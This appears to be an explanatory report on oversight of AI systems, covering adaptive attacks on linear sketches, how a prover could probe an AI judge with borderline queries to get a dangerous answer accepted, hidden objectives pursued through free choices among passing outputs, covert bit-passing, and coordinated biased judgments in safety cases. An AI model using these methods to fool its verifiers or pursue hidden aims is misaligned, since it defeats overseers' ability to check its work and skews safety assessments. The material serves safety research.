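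Chen and colleagues suggest making procedures robust through redundancy, for example by asking several people each question and taking the majority answer. This reduces accidental errors but doesn't make the contract check robust. With five raters per passage there are 5,000 answers, and a dishonest prover has to falsify three of them to hide the bad passage. Those three are 0.06 percent of the answers, compared with 0.1 percent before, so a checker needs 1,155 random checks instead of 693 for an even chance of finding a false answer. A more lenient rule, such as approving contracts with up to 50 bad passages, would allow a robust check but answer a different question.

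Robustness also protects against only a limited number of wrong answers. Suppose ε is 1 percent, and the phrase "broadly safe" appears in 5 percent of the questions. A looser reading of that phrase may then change far more answers than the theorem allows.

There is little evidence about how many useful procedures are robust. Guan and colleagues tested their protocol with an image classifier as the oracle. The classifier received six pixels of a handwritten digit and predicted whether the digit was, say, a 5, and the procedure took a majority vote over as many as 67 million such views. The verifier asked about 76 questions regardless of the number of views, with an error probability of about one in a trillion.

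However, the researchers had chosen 50 images for which the vote was robust. They also acknowledge that for a simple majority, the verifier could sample about as many views directly and wouldn't need a prover. The protocol becomes useful when a procedure processes the answers further or uses them to choose later questions, as in the two-level guide. Chen and colleagues leave open which realistic oversight tasks of this kind are robust, and the experiment didn't include any.

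## A norm estimator broken by questions in the borderline region

Checksums keep a prover from changing its answers during a single check, but if the same verifier judges many instances, the prover can learn from the verdicts. Hardt and Woodruff (2018, first presented in 2013) prove in *How Robust are Linear Sketches to Adaptive Inputs?* that this can break a gap guarantee. In their setting, a verifier that is almost always right on clear instances reveals its hidden random choices through its answers on borderline ones. An attacker can then construct clear instances that the verifier gets wrong. This is worse than repeated attempts against a verifier that makes fresh random choices each time, because this verifier reuses the same ones.

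### Linear sketches

A linear sketch compresses a long list of numbers into a short one. The input is a vector x with n entries, such as the number of packets that each of n computers has sent. The sketch is the product Ax, where A is a random matrix with r rows, usually far fewer than n. Each row measures how far x extends in one direction. When an entry of x changes, a program can update Ax without knowing the other entries, which makes sketches useful for data too large to store.

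A sketch is often used to estimate the Euclidean norm of x, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The simplest such sketch has a single row of random signs, +1 or −1. It multiplies each entry of x by the corresponding sign, adds up the results, and squares the total. Averaged over the random signs, this equals the squared norm of x, and more rows make the estimate more reliable. The number of questions the sketch can answer grows exponentially with the number of rows, r, as long as no question is chosen based on earlier answers.

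*The Adversarial Robustness of Sketching and Streaming Algorithms* (Woodruff and Zhou, 2026) describes a simple attack that uses earlier answers to choose later questions. The attacker starts with every entry at 0, sets one entry at a time to 1, and keeps each change only if the estimate rises enough. Against the one-row sketch with 1,000 entries, the attacker keeps about 500 entries, all with the same hidden sign. The true squared length is then about 500, but the estimate is about 500², or 250,000.

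### A promise problem about length

That attack relies on numerical estimates from one particular kind of sketch. Hardt and Woodruff's attack works on every linear sketch and needs only yes-or-no answers to a promise problem that they call GapNorm(B), where B is greater than 1:

- If the length of x is at most 1, the answer must be 0.
- If the length of x is at least B, the answer must be 1.
- Otherwise, either answer is acceptable.

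The score is the length of x, and the gap is B − 1. The sketch acts as the verifier and the attacker as the prover. The attacker chooses the vectors and sees the answers, but never sees A or Ax.

If A has fewer rows than columns, some nonzero vectors are orthogonal to all its rows. Such a vector can have any length, but its measurements are all zero, so the sketch can't distinguish it from the zero vector. Every small sketch therefore makes mistakes on some clear instances. It is useful only as long as nobody knows which instances those are, and the attacker tries to find them.

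### A sketch that reads one coordinate

Suppose x has two coordinates and B = 10. The sketch reads only the first coordinate and outputs 1 if its absolute value is above 3. The attacker doesn't know which direction the sketch reads. If the designer had picked that direction at random, the sketch would be correct about 81 percent of the time for any fixed vector of length 10, and always for vectors of length 1 or less.

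The attacker submits random vectors with normally distributed coordinates of standard deviation 3. About 94 percent have lengths between 1 and 10, where either answer is acceptable. The sketch returns 1 for about 32 percent of all queries. The square of each coordinate averages 9 over all queries. Among the queries for which the sketch returns 1, the square of the first coordinate averages about 23, while that of the second still averages 9.

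The queries that got a 1 form a cloud stretched along the direction that the sketch measures. The attacker can use this to estimate any hidden direction, and after 1,000 queries the estimate is typically off by about 3 degrees. The attacker then submits a vector of length 20 at right angles to the estimated direction. The sketch measures a value of about 1 and outputs 0, although the vector is clearly long.

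### The attack in many dimensions

With r hidden directions, the effect on each one can be tiny, so the attacker has to combine many answers. The attack runs in rounds:

1. Draw many random queries at each of a range of scales, where the scale sets their typical length.
2. If the sketch answers 1 too often at the shortest scales or 0 too often at the longest, stop, because it is already failing on clear instances.
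3. Otherwise, take the queries that got a 1 and calculate the direction in which they are most spread out. At some scale, this direction lies almost entirely within the space that the hidden directions span.
4. Make all later queries nearly perpendicular to the directions found so far, add a little noise in every direction to mask small errors, and start again.

After at most r rounds, the sketch measures almost nothing except the added noise. Its measurements of short and long queries then look alike, so some of its estimates must be wrong.

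Step 3 assumes that some scale reveals a hidden direction. Hardt and Woodruff prove that one does, whatever answers the sketch gives. For random queries, the sketch can estimate length only from a query's reading, which is the sum of its squared measurements, and different scales can produce the same reading.

We can add up, over all the scales, how far each query's reading lies above or below its scale's average, counting only queries that get a 1. If the sketch always answered 1, the total would be zero. Low readings contribute a negative amount, because most of the scales in the range have higher averages. But a correct sketch answers 0 for the lowest readings, which removes part of that negative amount and makes the total positive. So at some scale, the queries that get a 1 must have higher readings than average.

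Hardt and Woodruff's proof also implies, though they don't say so, that this scale lies in the borderline region. At each end of the range, a sketch that is almost always right on clear instances gives the same answer to almost every query, so its answers there reveal very little. The useful variation must come from the scales in between, where the sketch is allowed to give any answer.

The theorem covers every linear sketch with r rows, where r is at most n − O(log(nB)). For a million entries and B = 8, this includes sketches with more than 997,000 rows, which barely compress the data. With high probability, the attack finds a distribution of queries on which the sketch is wrong a constant fraction of the time. It uses a number of queries polynomial in r and B, in at most r rounds, and queries within a round don't depend on each other's answers. The attack works even if the sketch has unlimited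 computing power. Cryptography secure only against polynomial-time attackers can't protect the sketch, because the attack runs in polynomial time.

The published attack uses a polynomial number of queries, but too many to be practical. It needs on the order of B¹³n¹¹ queries at each scale in each round, ignoring logarithmic factors. For n = 1,000 and B = 8, that is more than 10⁴⁴.

### Other rules for borderline instances

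The theorem holds for every way of turning measurements into answers, so a more cautious threshold or a monotone rule doesn't help. Neither does adding a third answer, "unclear". The attacker can treat "unclear" as 0, and the resulting answers still solve GapNorm if the sketch is right on clear instances. Hardt and Woodruff don't discuss a third answer, but this follows from the theorem.

The leak would stop if every possible matrix gave the same solution to the promise problem, because the answers would then reveal nothing about which matrix the designer had drawn. Computer scientists call a randomized algorithm pseudo-deterministic if it almost always gives the same output for the same input. Gribelyuk, Lin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Lifting Linear Sketches* that such an algorithm withstands adaptive attacks.

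However, no small linear sketch can have this property. In *Pseudo-deterministic Streaming*, Goldwasser, Grossman and colleagues (2019) prove that a sketch needs a number of rows proportional to n to give one fixed estimate for each vector, accurate to within a constant factor. For any much smaller sketch, the estimate for some vector has an entropy of nearly one bit or more, about as unpredictable as a coin toss. In GapNorm, if a sketch is right on all clear instances, its answer can vary with the matrix only on borderline ones.

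### Attacks on integer data

Hardt and Woodruff's queries use real numbers with unlimited precision, while actual data streams consist of whole-number updates. The difference matters because a single measurement can store an entire vector of whole numbers if its weights are large enough. For example, if every entry is a digit from 0 to 9, weights of 1, 10, 100 and so on produce a number whose digits are the vector's entries. Rounding the random queries to whole numbers also destroys the symmetry that the original proof needs.

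Gribelyuk and colleagues attack sketches whose weights are whole numbers of at most polynomial size, using queries drawn from a discrete version of the normal distribution. The number of queries is polynomial in r and log n, and the attack works on sketches with up to n − o(n) rows. An attacker can carry it out by adding to and subtracting from the entries of a stream.

### How many queries are enough

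*No Escape from the Quadratic Barrier* (Cohen and Stemmer, October 2026) showed that about r² adaptive queries are enough to break any fixed matrix with r rows and more than 40r columns, for a fixed relative accuracy and ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. Known defenses keep a suitable sketch accurate for about r² queries, so neither the attack nor the defenses can improve much. For a sketch with 1,000 rows, the limit is on the order of a million queries.

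The attack works even if whoever answers the queries knows the matrix, the attacker's program, all earlier queries and the distribution of the next one, and can change the answering rule every time. With probability at least 90 percent, the attacker obtains a batch of queries on which almost half the answers are wrong, about as many as if each answer were chosen by coin toss.

In this attack, each query has a number called the signal in one coordinate and random noise in 40r others. The length of the noise hardly varies, so judging the length of the query amounts to judging the signal. After each batch, the attacker multiplies each query's noise vector by the answer to that query, +1 for "long" or −1 for "short", and adds up the results. The attacker uses this sum to help reshape the noise so that it interferes more with measuring the signal.

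Most of these queries are clear instances. If the attacker aims for an error rate of 40 percent, less than about 13 percent of the signals fall in the borderline range, where either answer is acceptable. But the proof suggests that this small share reveals the matrix. The useful correlation between answers and noise is proportional to how fast the average answer changes as the signal grows. If the answers are almost always right on clear instances, nearly all of that change occurs in the borderline range. The clear queries let the attacker check whether the sketch has started to fail.

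The attack needs fewer queries when the gap is narrower. If the thresholds differ by a fraction of about α, it needs roughly r + α²r² queries. With 1,000 rows and α = 0.03, that is about 2,000 instead of a million, again ignoring constants and logarithms. If the verifier behaves like a sketch, a designer who raises the lower threshold to keep mediocre fever answers from passing could therefore make the verifier easier to attack without realizing it.

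### Defenses and what they guarantee

The next table compares the main options for a sketch with r rows at a fixed accuracy, leaving out constant and logarithmic factors.

| Method | Adaptive queries it can withstand | With 1,000 rows |
|---|---|---|
| Use new rows for each query | r | 1,000 |
| Reuse the rows but add noise to the answers | r² | 1 million |
| Any answering rule with a fixed matrix | at most r² | at most 1 million |

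Drawing a new random matrix for every query would prevent the attacker from learning anything useful. A sketch can approximate this by dividing its rows into blocks and using each block for only one query, but the blocks soon run out. New ones often can't be added, because computing their measurements requires the original data, which the sketch was meant to replace. Using one block per round of queries instead forces an attacker to use almost r rounds.

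The attack still works if the estimator keeps the same matrix and adds fresh randomness to each answer. Hardt and Woodruff extend their theorem to this case, since the attacker never repeats a query and needs only the hidden directions to stay the same.

Adding noise to the answers can still slow the attacker down. The defenses that withstand r² queries use differential privacy, a technique that limits how much a program's output reveals about any single piece of hidden data. Here the hidden data is the matrix rather than the personal records that the technique usually protects.

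Cohen and Stemmer explain where the square comes from. A good sketch has an error of about 1/√r that depends on the matrix, and adding noise of about the size of α hides most of it. Each answer then reveals on the order of 1/(α²r) bits about the matrix. The attacker needs about r bits to find a distribution on which the sketch fails, which takes about α²r² queries.

They prove this for a family of attacks that includes their own, assuming the responder knows the average and spread of the noise in each query. Without that knowledge, the general guarantee is only about α⁴r² queries. A responder that keeps track of earlier queries can achieve α²r², but only if r is large compared with 1/α⁴, which is 10,000 when α = 0.1.

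One defense is to limit how often the estimator's answer changes. If the entries of a vector can only grow, its length can only grow too. A sketch that reports the length to the nearest power of 2 then changes its answer only about 20 times as the length goes from 1 to a million. Woodruff and Zhou describe how a designer can prepare a separate sketch for each change and switch to a new one whenever the answer changes. The attacker learns little from an answer that stays the same. This defense needs many more sketches when the attacker can also subtract, because the length can then rise and fall as often as the attacker likes.

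Woodruff and Zhou also present an algorithm that withstands adaptive attacks on streams with both additions and subtractions. Its memory grows only polynomially in log n and 1/ε, where ε is the permitted relative error. The impossibility theorems don't apply to it because it isn't a linear sketch. Cohen and Stemmer explain that recent algorithms for such streams refresh what they store as the data arrive. Because each of these algorithms works on a single stream, they can't replace a fixed summary that several parties compute separately and then combine.

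### Human and learned judges

These theorems concern a fixed linear summary that an attacker can query many times with almost any vector. The attack is only an analogy for human raters, because they may change their minds or notice that someone is sending them strange questions, and their judgments aren't a linear function of anything an attacker can list.

The analogy is closer for AI models. Cohen and Stemmer point out that many attacks on learned models also change inputs at random and use the model's responses to find which changes matter. They also consider a model with a fixed layer that compresses its input and later layers that are repeatedly retrained on the current inputs. In an idealized version of this setting, accurate predictions guide the attacker to inputs for which the compressed layer has lost essential information. Retraining the later layers doesn't prevent this. Periodically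 replacing the compressing layer might, but the paper doesn't prove it. The paper also leaves open when real trained models behave like the idealized one, and whether similar attacks work on nonlinear summaries.

Suppose a classifier checks answers about fever for warning signs and for the size of the dose, but ignores whether the dose is in milligrams or milliliters. A prover submits hundreds of borderline answers with small variations and finds that the verdict often changes when it removes a warning but never when it changes the unit. It then submits an answer with every warning in place and a dangerous dose in the wrong unit. The earlier verdicts were all permissible because those answers were borderline, but the prover learned from them how to get a clearly bad answer accepted.

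It matters to a designer whether the verifier makes new random choices for each run or reuses old ones. The debate and audit protocols draw new random numbers for each run, so past verdicts don't help a prover predict them. But if the same AI judge answers the final question every time, a prover may see its verdicts on a very large number of instances during training. To measure how often the judge errs on the instances this prover will submit, testers would need to attack the judge adaptively, with at least as many queries as the prover will have.

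## Choosing among outputs that all pass

In the attack on the norm estimator, the verifier accepts a clearly bad instance, but a prover can sometimes do harm without causing any such error. Most requests to an AI model have many acceptable answers, and the model chooses which one to give. Over thousands of tasks, a misaligned model (one whose aims differ from its developers') could use these choices to further its own aims, even if a verifier judges every answer correctly.

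*Unexploitable search* (Hilton, Pfau and Irving, 2025) calls this the exploitable search problem. Suppose a model answers 10,000 questions about children's fevers, and an answer is correct if it names any of four equally good brands of paracetamol. If the model always names the same brand, no single answer does harm, but together the answers could shift a market. The post gives more serious examples: code that works but is easier to attack later, and research advice that is sound but consistently leaves out what the researchers have overlooked.

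Stricter thresholds don't solve this problem, because all four versions of the fever answer are clearly good and even a verifier that rejected every borderline answer would accept them. A promise problem lets the verifier give either verdict on borderline instances, but the difficulty here comes from the prover's freedom to choose among instances that pass.

### A known reward and a hidden objective

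Let R(x, y) be the known reward, from 0 to 1, for output y on input x. An agent's average reward is the expected value of R over the inputs it receives. Nobody can efficiently find the best output for every input, so Hilton and colleagues compare agents with A*, an agent whose average reward is close to the best that is feasible. An agent may also have a hidden objective of maximizing another reward, S.

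The task is to design a training game with two properties at every approximate equilibrium, meaning any pair of strategies from which neither player can gain much by changing only its own:

- The agent's average R is within ε of that of A*.
- The agent can't score highly on S.

A second version of the problem doesn't mention S and supposes that the agent wants to pass on secret information through its choice of output. With four equally good brands, each answer can carry two bits, so 10,000 answers can carry 20,000 bits, or about 2,500 characters of text. Hilton and colleagues argue that if no agent can send much information this way, none can do much to optimize a hidden objective either. The argument is about how much information the game allows an agent to send, because an agent that always made the same harmful choice would actually send none.

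### Taking away the choice

The obvious remedy is to choose at random. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, introduced an early version, Jessica Taylor's "quantilizers", which choose at random among good options instead of taking the best one. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking from a large heap of apples that contains one rotten apple. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) proves a bound for agents whose observed reward is wrong in some states. The bound is useful when few of the high-reward states are corrupt, but gives no guarantee when all of them could be. Random choice helps there only because an optimizing agent would seek out the corrupt states.

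Making a model choose at random among long texts is hard. One could reward variety directly, or train the model to give each output with a probability proportional to its reward. Hilton and colleagues expect fully achieving this to be intractable. A model that only partly achieves it can appear random by varying the names of variables in its code while making the same important choice every time.

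A verifier could instead use a hash function, which turns any text into a string of apparently random bits, and accept only outputs whose hash starts with k zeros. Finding one takes about 2^k attempts. With k = 10, that is about 1,000 attempts, and the model can simply reword the answer it would have given anyway until a version passes. *Computational Complexity Theory*, a list of research problems from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), points out this weakness. Removing all of the model's freedom in writing a long program might require k to be in the thousands, and then nobody could find an acceptable output.

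### The game between Alice and Bob

*Unexploitable search* proposes a game that forces the model to vary its important choices. Alice is the model, and Bob is an opponent:

1. Bob sees the input and secretly chooses a classifier that labels some outputs "evil".
2. Alice chooses an output.
3. If the classifier doesn't label it evil, Alice wins.
4. If the classifier does, Bob wins if he can produce an output with a similar reward that it doesn't label evil. Otherwise Alice wins.

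Bob doesn't know Alice's hidden objective. He wins by predicting which outputs she favors, and his classifier need not have anything to do with harm. The last rule stops him from labeling everything evil. Because the rules don't penalize Alice for a low R, training would have to reward R separately.

Suppose four outputs pass the check. Outputs 1 and 2 are good, and outputs 3 and 4 are harmful. Bob does best with a classifier that rejects every output except the one Alice is least likely to choose.

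| Alice's strategy | Output that Bob spares | Alice wins | Harmful outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 3 | 1, 2 or 4 | never | 100 percent |
| 3 or 4, equally often | 1 or 2 | never | 100 percent |
| 1 or 2, equally often | 3 or 4 | never | 0 percent |
| 3 with probability 40 percent, the others 20 percent each | 1, 2 or 4 | 20 percent | 60 percent |
| All four equally often | any | 25 percent | 50 percent |

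Alice can't do better than the last row, because some output always has a probability of 25 percent or less. Bob must also choose at random which output to spare, or Alice would choose that one. With unlimited computing power, this is the only equilibrium. (The formula in the post could also mean that Bob labels only one output evil, but he would then win just 25 percent of the time, and the proof sketch doesn't fit that reading.)

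The result depends on Hilton and colleagues' "symmetric solutions assumption" that every bad output has a good one near it with a similar visible reward. They have in mind outputs that are bad only because of a few subtle flaws, which could be removed without lowering the reward much. They conclude that at least half of Alice's outputs are good at equilibrium, which they call a "weak goal" and a starting point.

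However, the assumption as stated doesn't guarantee even that, because several bad outputs may be near the same good one. If a program can contain either, both or neither of two subtle flaws, three of its four versions are bad, and Alice chooses a bad one 75 percent of the time. With five possible flaws, 31 of the 32 versions are bad. Guaranteeing one half requires that each bad output have its own good counterpart. The post doesn't discuss this, though it acknowledges that "near" still needs a definition.

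The incentive to randomize also becomes very weak when many outputs pass. With 1,000 passing outputs, if Bob plays his best response, Alice wins 0.1 percent of the time by choosing uniformly and never wins by always giving the same output. But if Bob spares each output equally often, Alice can give the same harmful output every time and still win 0.1 percent of the time. Neither player could then gain more than 0.1 percentage points by switching, so this is an approximate equilibrium unless the tolerance is smaller than that. This is a serious problem because real training reaches approximate equilibria at best.

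Hilton and colleagues propose a smaller set of classifiers that would strengthen this incentive. Bob could write a short prompt, and the classifier would label an output evil if a language model assigns it a lower probability with the prompt than without it. No short prompt describes an arbitrary renaming of variables, so Alice wouldn't need to randomize over such details. This version works only if short prompts can describe every property that matters for safety. It can also fail if Alice and Bob share a misaligned goal and collude.

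### The game may reward harmful outputs

In the table, Alice never wins if she gives only good outputs. Ryan Greenblatt raises this problem in the comments on the post. He argues that if a set of classifiers includes one that detects harm, it presumably also includes its opposite, which labels harmless outputs evil. Bob can use that classifier against a model that is always harmless, so the game would encourage the model to be harmful about half the time. Greenblatt doesn't see how to reduce that to nearly zero.

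A smaller set of classifiers can make this worse. Suppose 10 of 1,000 acceptable outputs are harmful, so choosing uniformly produces a harmful one 1 percent of the time. If Bob can choose only between "harmful" and "harmless", Alice has to give harmful outputs half the time, because Bob would exploit any other proportion.

Hilton and colleagues reply that most short prompts would have nothing to do with safety. Against a harmless model, Bob would mostly choose classifiers for irrelevant features that the model rarely produces, such as drawing on a particular research paper. Against a model that pursues a hidden objective, he would choose classifiers that penalize it. They also expect that it would be difficult to combine harmful properties in one output without visibly lowering its reward, but not difficult to combine their opposites.

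They then distinguish three aims. The weakest is to stop a model from giving the same kind of output every time. A stronger aim is to prevent its choices on different tasks from serving the same hidden objective. The strongest is to make harmful outputs of every kind rare, and they doubt that the game can achieve this for deliberately placed weaknesses in code. This largely concedes Greenblatt's point. The game might prevent a model from consistently pursuing one harmful aim, but it wouldn't make the model harmless.

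Another comment questions the example of research advice. If people would recognize an omission once someone pointed it out, they could give the more complete of two answers a higher reward. The incomplete answer would then be underperformance, not a free choice. The reply is that explanations may be hard to find, and that harm may build up over many steps, none of which looks wrong by itself. The problem is therefore narrower than the example suggests and covers only harms that nobody can recognize in a single output.

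### Staying close to human behavior

Greenblatt prefers to penalize a model for giving outputs that a careful person would be unlikely to give. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from that person's. If the person would choose a harmful output 1 percent of the time, a model that always chooses one has a divergence of at least log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits. Unlike the game, the penalty favors harmless outputs whenever the person does.

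The penalty does little against choices that people often make. If experts name each of the four brands of paracetamol equally often, always naming the same one adds only two bits per answer to the penalty. A penalty large enough to prevent this might also prevent many real improvements on human answers. *An issue with training schemers with supervised fine-tuning*, a write-up of Greenblatt's ideas, accordingly claims only that the penalty prevents failures that take a great deal of optimization and that a person would almost never produce.

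Since people can't supply a probability for every word, another model has to learn to imitate them, and that model may itself be misaligned. If it were trained only on complete human answers, it could detect partway through a text that no person had written it, and then behave differently. The write-up's solution is to train the imitator on passages of about 200 words that people write to continue texts an AI began.

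Hilton and colleagues agree that such a penalty would be worth having, but object that this method needs a steady supply of human work and ties the model to human ability. They want a method for systems that do research at or above that level. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) raises a more fundamental difficulty. In unfamiliar situations, an imitator is uncertain what a person would do, so it gives some probability to actions that no person would take. An agent can exploit these actions while staying close to the imitator. Cohen and colleagues suggest an imitator that asks for help when uncertain, which again requires people to be available.

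### Little evidence so far

Nobody seems to have published a test of the game. Hilton and colleagues describe one that would persuade them, in which researchers train a model to write code with vulnerabilities and then see whether playing the game brings the rate of vulnerabilities back to normal. AISI's *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning* lists such a testing protocol, a simple benchmark and a comparison with other ways of encouraging variety as topics on which AISI knows of no earlier work. AISI's list of theoretical problems also includes whether one could prove that a system makes no use of its free choices.

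Experiments on simpler games suggest that language models are poor at randomizing without help. In matching pennies, two players each choose one of two options. One wins if the choices match and the other wins if they differ, so playing well requires being unpredictable. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) measured how much an opponent could gain by learning a model's habits. The gain ranged from 16 percent of the opponent's normal payoff against Gemini 3.8 Flash to 56 percent against Nemotron 3.5 Lightning. When the models had access to a randomizer, the largest gain was 14 percent. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (2025) finds that the training that turns a raw model into an assistant seems to make it easier to predict in such games.

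A randomizer works well when a model is choosing between two options. To use one for a research plan, the model would first have to list the important alternatives, and a misaligned model could leave some out.

### When borderline outputs are tolerable

An accepted output may be borderline, or harmful in a way the check doesn't measure. Whether this is tolerable depends on how much damage a few such outputs can do. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) makes this condition explicit. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. The paper's example is an AI model that does research in an offline datacenter, sends back a paper after perhaps 12 hours, and starts again after a reset. Developers train the model through debate and continue training it while it works.

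The argument requires a low-stakes setting, in which no small number of bad decisions can cause serious harm. If L is the most that one decision can cost and k is the number of decisions between rounds of training, then

L · k

must be small compared with everything at stake. If a decision can cost at most $10 and developers retrain the model after every 1,000 decisions, a new kind of error can cost at most $10,000 before training begins to correct it.

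Buhl and colleagues also estimate Z, the smallest number of bad actions that could cause an unacceptable outcome. They assume the worst about each error and argue that there will be fewer than Z errors. Suppose the model takes 1,000 actions per run, makes errors in 0.5 percent of them, and would need 20 bad actions to sabotage a result. It makes five errors per run on average, and if these occur independently, the chance of 20 or more in one run is below one in a million. But if errors from separate runs can add up, four runs produce 20 on average. The safety case therefore depends on resetting the datacenter between runs.

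Neither of these limits applies to free choices. An output that passes every check doesn't count toward the error rate, so all 1,000 actions could serve a hidden objective, not just five. Retraining doesn't help either, because these outputs already receive full reward. At $10 per decision, the loss after a million decisions could be $10 million, however often the developers retrain. This is an inference from the definitions, though Buhl and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that debate may miss errors that are individually innocuous but harmful in total. They mention unexploitable search as work in progress on this problem.

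### How small harms add up

Suppose a company uses a model's judgments to estimate the risk of deploying a new system. Each judgment is borderline, and the model can move the estimate up or down by 0.001 percentage points without anyone objecting. If the choices are independent and equally likely to go either way, they mostly cancel out, and the typical error after N judgments grows in proportion to the square root of N. If every choice goes the same way, the error grows in proportion to N.

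| Judgments | Independent | Pairwise correlation of 0.01 | Coordinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 points | 0.014 points | 0.1 points |
| 1,000 | 0.03 points | 0.10 points | 1 point |
| 10,000 | 0.1 points | 1.0 point | 10 points |

After 10,000 coordinated judgments, a true risk of 12 percent looks like 2 percent, although no judgment was off by more than 0.001 percentage points. The middle column shows that large errors can build up without a hidden objective. For N judgments with a correlation r between each pair, the typical error is 0.001 · √(N(1 + (N − 1)r)) points, so at N = 10,000 even a correlation of 0.01 makes the error about ten times as large as it would be if the judgments were independent. Bowkis and colleagues expect such correlations because copies of a model share their weights and training data. They warn that this can make a safety assessment badly wrong even if no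 single piece of evidence is.

Randomizing prevents this kind of harm because the errors cancel out. It also helps if the harm requires a specific combination of choices. If a plan works only when the model makes the harmful choice in all ten tasks, a model that makes that choice half the time succeeds about once in 1,024 attempts. But if any ten harmful choices out of 100 are enough, that model will almost certainly succeed, since it makes about 50. Reducing harmful outputs to one half, the weak goal of the game, is therefore useful only against harms that need coordination.

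Resetting a model between tasks doesn't prevent coordination either. Buhl and colleagues note that separate runs might coordinate without communicating, because the same underlying system produces them. Coordination only requires each copy to choose the lower estimate.

They suggest looking for suspicious correlations between outputs over long periods. If an unbiased model would choose the lower estimate half the time, testers need about 800 judgments for an 80 percent chance of detecting a model that chooses it 55 percent of the time. A bias of that size moves the estimate by one point over 10,000 judgments. But the testers would have to know which bias to look for and how often an unbiased model chooses the lower estimate. For borderline judgments, there may be no agreed answer to the second question.
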